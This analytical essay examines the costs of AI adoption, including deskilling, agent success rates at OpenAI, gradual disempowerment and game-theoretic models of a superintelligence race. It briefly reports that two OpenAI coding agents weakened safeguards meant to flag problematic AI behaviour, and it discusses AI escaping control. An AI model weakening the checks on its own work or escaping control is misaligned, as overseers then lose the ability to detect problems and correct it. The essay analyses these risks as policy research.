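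To estimate a frequency, researchers need a list of all the organizations that could have adopted a technology at some date, drawn up without regard to what happened to them later. They then have to follow every one, including those that closed or merged. They also need many adopters. Twenty adopters followed for ten years would have about four failures at a yearly risk of 2% and eight at 4%, and chance could easily produce six in either case. The threshold in the example lies between those two risks, so the difference matters. With 100 adopters the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which a researcher could usually tell apart. An industry with hundreds of similar firms can provide that much evidence in a few years, but there are too few great powers to provide it even over a century.

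## How far the evidence applies to an AI race

Even a complete record of past adoptions could mislead, because AI differs from muskets, snowmobiles and factory robots. It can improve greatly within months of adoption, and it may eventually do all the work of the people who use it. A lead in AI might also let one competitor win before it suffers any harm from adoption.

### Skills that nobody may need again

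If AI soon does a task better than any person, an organization loses little when its staff forget how to do it. AI research is a good place to test this objection because the companies that build the best models also use them heavily.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks for staff without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may be because researchers chose more suitable tasks to delegate.

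Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and delegating it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour. If the agent fails, the person still has to do the whole task.

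| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task |
|---|---|
| No agent | 3 hours |
| 25% | 3.25 hours |
| 46% | 2.62 hours |
| 79% | 1.63 hours |

Delegation saves time only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time, because checking its work takes a third as long as doing the task. Even when the agent succeeds 79% of the time, people have to recognize its failures and do those tasks themselves, which is about a fifth of the total. If they lose the skill to recognize failures, their average time per task falls to one hour and they seem more productive, but about a fifth of their work is wrong.

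Failures also add up in longer projects. If a project consists of five independent tasks, agents that succeed at 79% of tasks will finish only 31% of projects without help, while agents that succeed at 99% will finish 95%.

Agents may reach such rates, and if they do, many skills can lapse harmlessly. The deskilling studies mostly used older systems, so they are better evidence about how people lose skills than about which skills will still matter in a few years. Organizations may struggle to tell when a skill has become obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

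The skill of judging work may stay useful longest where no automatic test can tell good work from bad. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

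In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement, and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they also said agents had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Human judgement may therefore be only a temporary advantage.

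Organizations still have reasons to keep a skill as AI improves. A more capable model can still become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for 19 days. Capable agents can also interfere with the checks on their work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An organization that relies on such safeguards needs people, or a separate system, that can detect when they stop working.

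### Stronger organizations with less human control

If AI overcomes all these problems and replaces people entirely, an organization could become stronger while its workers, managers and owners lose control of it. Evidence that past adopters became weaker does not address this possibility, which is the main concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Workers can strike, and consumers can take their money elsewhere. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

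All of this could happen without an economic decline. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy through investments or public payments while making a smaller share of economic decisions. The economy could grow rapidly throughout, so the problem would not show up in profits or national income.

The historical evidence is still relevant to how people might lose control. As long as people catch costly mistakes, strict oversight can make a firm stronger, and competition won't necessarily eliminate that oversight. Once their checks add nothing, oversight loses this protection. A firm that wants human control then has to pay for it, and may survive only if its rivals are also required to keep people in control.

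Deskilling makes people more likely to lose control of a technology. The Finnish accountants had full authority over their software but could not say what its replacement needed to do. Similarly, a board of directors could keep the legal right to overrule an AI system after everyone who could judge its decisions had left. The evidence on lost skills therefore supports the fear that people will lose control, even though it weakens the claim that adopters always become stronger.

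Whether to accept this exchange is partly a question of values. Shareholders might accept a company that nobody fully understands if it pays them well. Citizens have more reason to refuse a government like that, because they can't sell their stake in it as shareholders can.

### When a brief lead is enough

A lead can matter even if it soon disappears, as it did for the Māori tribes that kept land they had won with muskets. If adopting AI weakens an organization, that might likewise happen too late to help the rivals it has already beaten.

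AI could create such a lead by speeding up its own development. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

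At that rate, a developer would gain 0.9 years' worth of progress every year on a rival that continued at the old pace. If both accelerated equally, a three-month lead would still last three months, but it could be more valuable because it would represent 5.7 months of progress at the old pace.

Even a larger lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. To dominate a nuclear power today, a country would also need a way to prevent nuclear retaliation.

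Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that AI will give the United States such dominance over China soon enough to justify a race. Mateusz points out that the United States did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite having much greater power, and that modern states have failed to establish contact with the people of North Sentinel Island, who have only simple tools. The last example is weak, because no state has had a strong reason to overpower the islanders.

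If the winner gained only a partial advantage, it might win a war but only by suffering terrible damage, so it would still have to bargain with its rivals. The competition would continue, so the skill and security it had lost would matter. Alternatively, both sides might become more dangerous without either gaining a usable lead, much as both superpowers did after deploying missiles with multiple warheads.

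A firm needs much less than military dominance to drive a rival out of business. A two-year price cut may be enough if the rival is small and has little cash. The timing objection therefore applies more readily to small, cash-poor firms than to nuclear-armed states.

### The race to build superintelligence

A state can adopt AI widely without joining the race to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

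Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing also make the race self-defeating. Like the race's supporters, they assume that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They don't defend these assumptions, but derive three dangers from them.

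An AI race risks war between great powers because a state whose rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. It might strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. A racing state could avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand the threat, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. It could try to hide its AI project, but the project's size would make secrecy difficult. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but the race would then be close, with no time to spare for safety. Spies could erase the state's lead by stealing the technology, yet security good enough to stop them would give rivals more reason to attack.

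Loss of control would be especially dangerous because a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat the state that built it. It is also more likely if AI can give one state a decisive advantage. Such a lead probably requires very rapid improvement, since rivals could catch up or intervene if AI improved gradually. Rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling each new system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

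Even a controlled superintelligence could damage liberal democracy. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make it much easier for them to stage a coup. A hurried, secret project would also leave the public little say in how it was run.

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and races only if it expects the other to race. This table gives one state's payoffs, using the numbers in the paper:

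| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the best choice in every case. That contradicts the accompanying explanation, so the version above follows the explanation.

If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10q if it holds back and 1 + q if it races. Holding back is better when q is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%.

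### A state that would rather win alone

The conclusion depends heavily on the low value of racing alone. If a state valued it at 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose victory is worth 20, mutual restraint is worth 10, and any of the three dangers would reduce the value of victory to zero. If a state had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each danger, it would have a 51% chance of avoiding all three, and racing alone would be worth slightly more than 10. At 75% for each danger, the chance of avoiding all three falls to 42%, and mutual restraint is worth more. A small difference in estimated risk can therefore determine which dilemma the states face, and Katzke and Futerman do not estimate these risks.

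In one example, a rational state does race. The United States believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore races, although doing so endangers everyone. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, as long as the United States attached no extra value to winning.

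Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model when a state would give up a chance of victory. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The model has four possible situations:

| Situation | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe too much to race |
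| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

Preemption is most likely when the two states are almost level. A pause is easier to sustain when the loser of a race would keep more of the benefits, and when neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

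A simplified calculation shows when a state would prefer a joint pause to racing alone. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. Racing alone carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and otherwise brings a safe victory, while a joint pause gives each state an even chance of a safe victory later. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing 0.5, so pausing is better if C is above about 2.3. If the loser would keep 30% of the winner's benefit, the threshold falls to about 1.3. But if defeat is worth 0 and a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, it would race unless C were above 24. For a pause, governments must therefore agree that a catastrophe is reasonably likely as well as terrible.

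Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited but improving, because experts and the public increasingly worry about uncontrolled AI. But opinion polls are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it was about to win the race.

Experiments may help show whether people follow such calculations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Over a whole race, two players who always act safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always act unsafely can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. The experiment found that falling behind drove unsafe development. This resembles the laggard's behaviour in Roussel's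 subversion case and suggests that a pause would be most fragile when one side believed it was losing.

*The Manhattan Trap* has two further weaknesses. It treats a threat to democracy as a threat to the state, but a leader who expects to control the superintelligence may welcome the extra power. It also assumes that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI agents to develop their next commercial models, so superintelligence might emerge from a company's normal business. A treaty would then have to cover the largest AI companies, and Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They also concede that inspections would be harder if developers needed much less computing power or could spread it over many sites.

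### The cases for speed and restraint

The US government has mostly chosen speed. The Department of War's January memorandum demands systems whose parts the military can replace "at commercial velocity to maintain overmatch" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). Singh objects that the memorandum assumes a race without arguing that there is one. In June a presidential memorandum told national-security agencies to move faster and build closer relationships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

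*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for restraint, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more trade and diplomacy. CSIS still wants the United States to lead in AI and recommends heavy investment at home and lighter regulation. It disagrees with the Department of War mainly about the danger from China. CSIS thinks a Chinese lead matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security, which nuclear weapons make unlikely.

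CSIS also suggests replacing soldiers with drones and intelligence officers with algorithms to make the armed forces smaller and cheaper. Enemies will try to disable these machines, and when they fail, there could be too few trained people left to take over. CSIS's case for fewer wars, however, is compatible with the evidence on adoption.

Kapoor and colleagues question how quickly AI can change society. They expect rapid technical progress but think people and organizations will adapt more slowly. For example, AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs while clinical trials still take years. They want existing institutions to change, and ask how to make the trials faster. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

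Data on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, partly support their view. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. But the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so a tool can spread quickly even if organizations take longer to benefit from it.

If organizational change does set the pace, a firm that waits has more time before its rivals pull ahead. But it will need longer to catch up, because reorganizing its work may take years, even though it can buy a better model in a day.

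Not all developers favour speed, either. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI described how it was accelerating its research. These positions are compatible in a trust dilemma, where a company may prefer that everyone slow down but continue to race until its rivals agree.

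### Choices for a firm, an army and a state

Full adoption makes most sense for a firm when the tool works well without a skilled user and mistakes are easy to correct, because the tool is then more likely to be above the threshold at which adoption leaves the firm permanently better off. A selective adopter could follow the pattern in OpenAI's figures by delegating most monitoring while having programmers keep practicing the code that agents usually get wrong. It should repeat the comparison whenever a new model arrives, because the right division of work may change within months.

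Delay suits a firm whose customers are loyal or whose rivals are gaining little. While it waits, the firm can run small trials and work out how it would check AI's output, which makes later adoption quicker. A firm with little cash in a market where prices are falling fast may not be able to wait.

An army cannot choose when a war will start, so delay is riskier for it than for most firms. Full adoption is risky too, because an enemy can attack the technology at the worst moment. Armies therefore have a reason to adopt AI selectively, using it heavily for supply and planning while their units regularly practise fighting without it. The Department of War plans to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which could discourage this training.

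The US armed forces are already close to full adoption in some areas. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes AI as central to American warfighting. Yet the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). With so few people checking its AI systems, the military is less likely to notice if they make it weaker.

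A military can get some protection against its suppliers. Chen (2026) reports in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* that the June memorandum forbids companies to alter a model without approval while the military is using it. This prevents unexpected changes but could also delay repairs. The military would still need a backup in case the model stopped working.

A state can adopt AI widely in business and medicine, be selective in its armed forces, and refuse to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can seek a general technological lead without joining a race to superintelligence. States that cannot afford to join that race still have to decide which suppliers to depend on and which services must keep working if a supplier withdraws. Building AI at home only partly reduces this dependence, because the industry needs minerals such as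 gallium, and China controls 98% of the world's gallium, according to CSIS.

For the few states that could build superintelligence, pausing alone is much riskier than pausing together. A state that pauses alone could lose the race to a rival, and it would still be in danger if a rival lost control of its AI. Supporting a joint pause is less risky because the state can negotiate and prepare inspections while it continues ordinary AI development. Before deciding whether to pause, it would learn more about whether its rivals would too.
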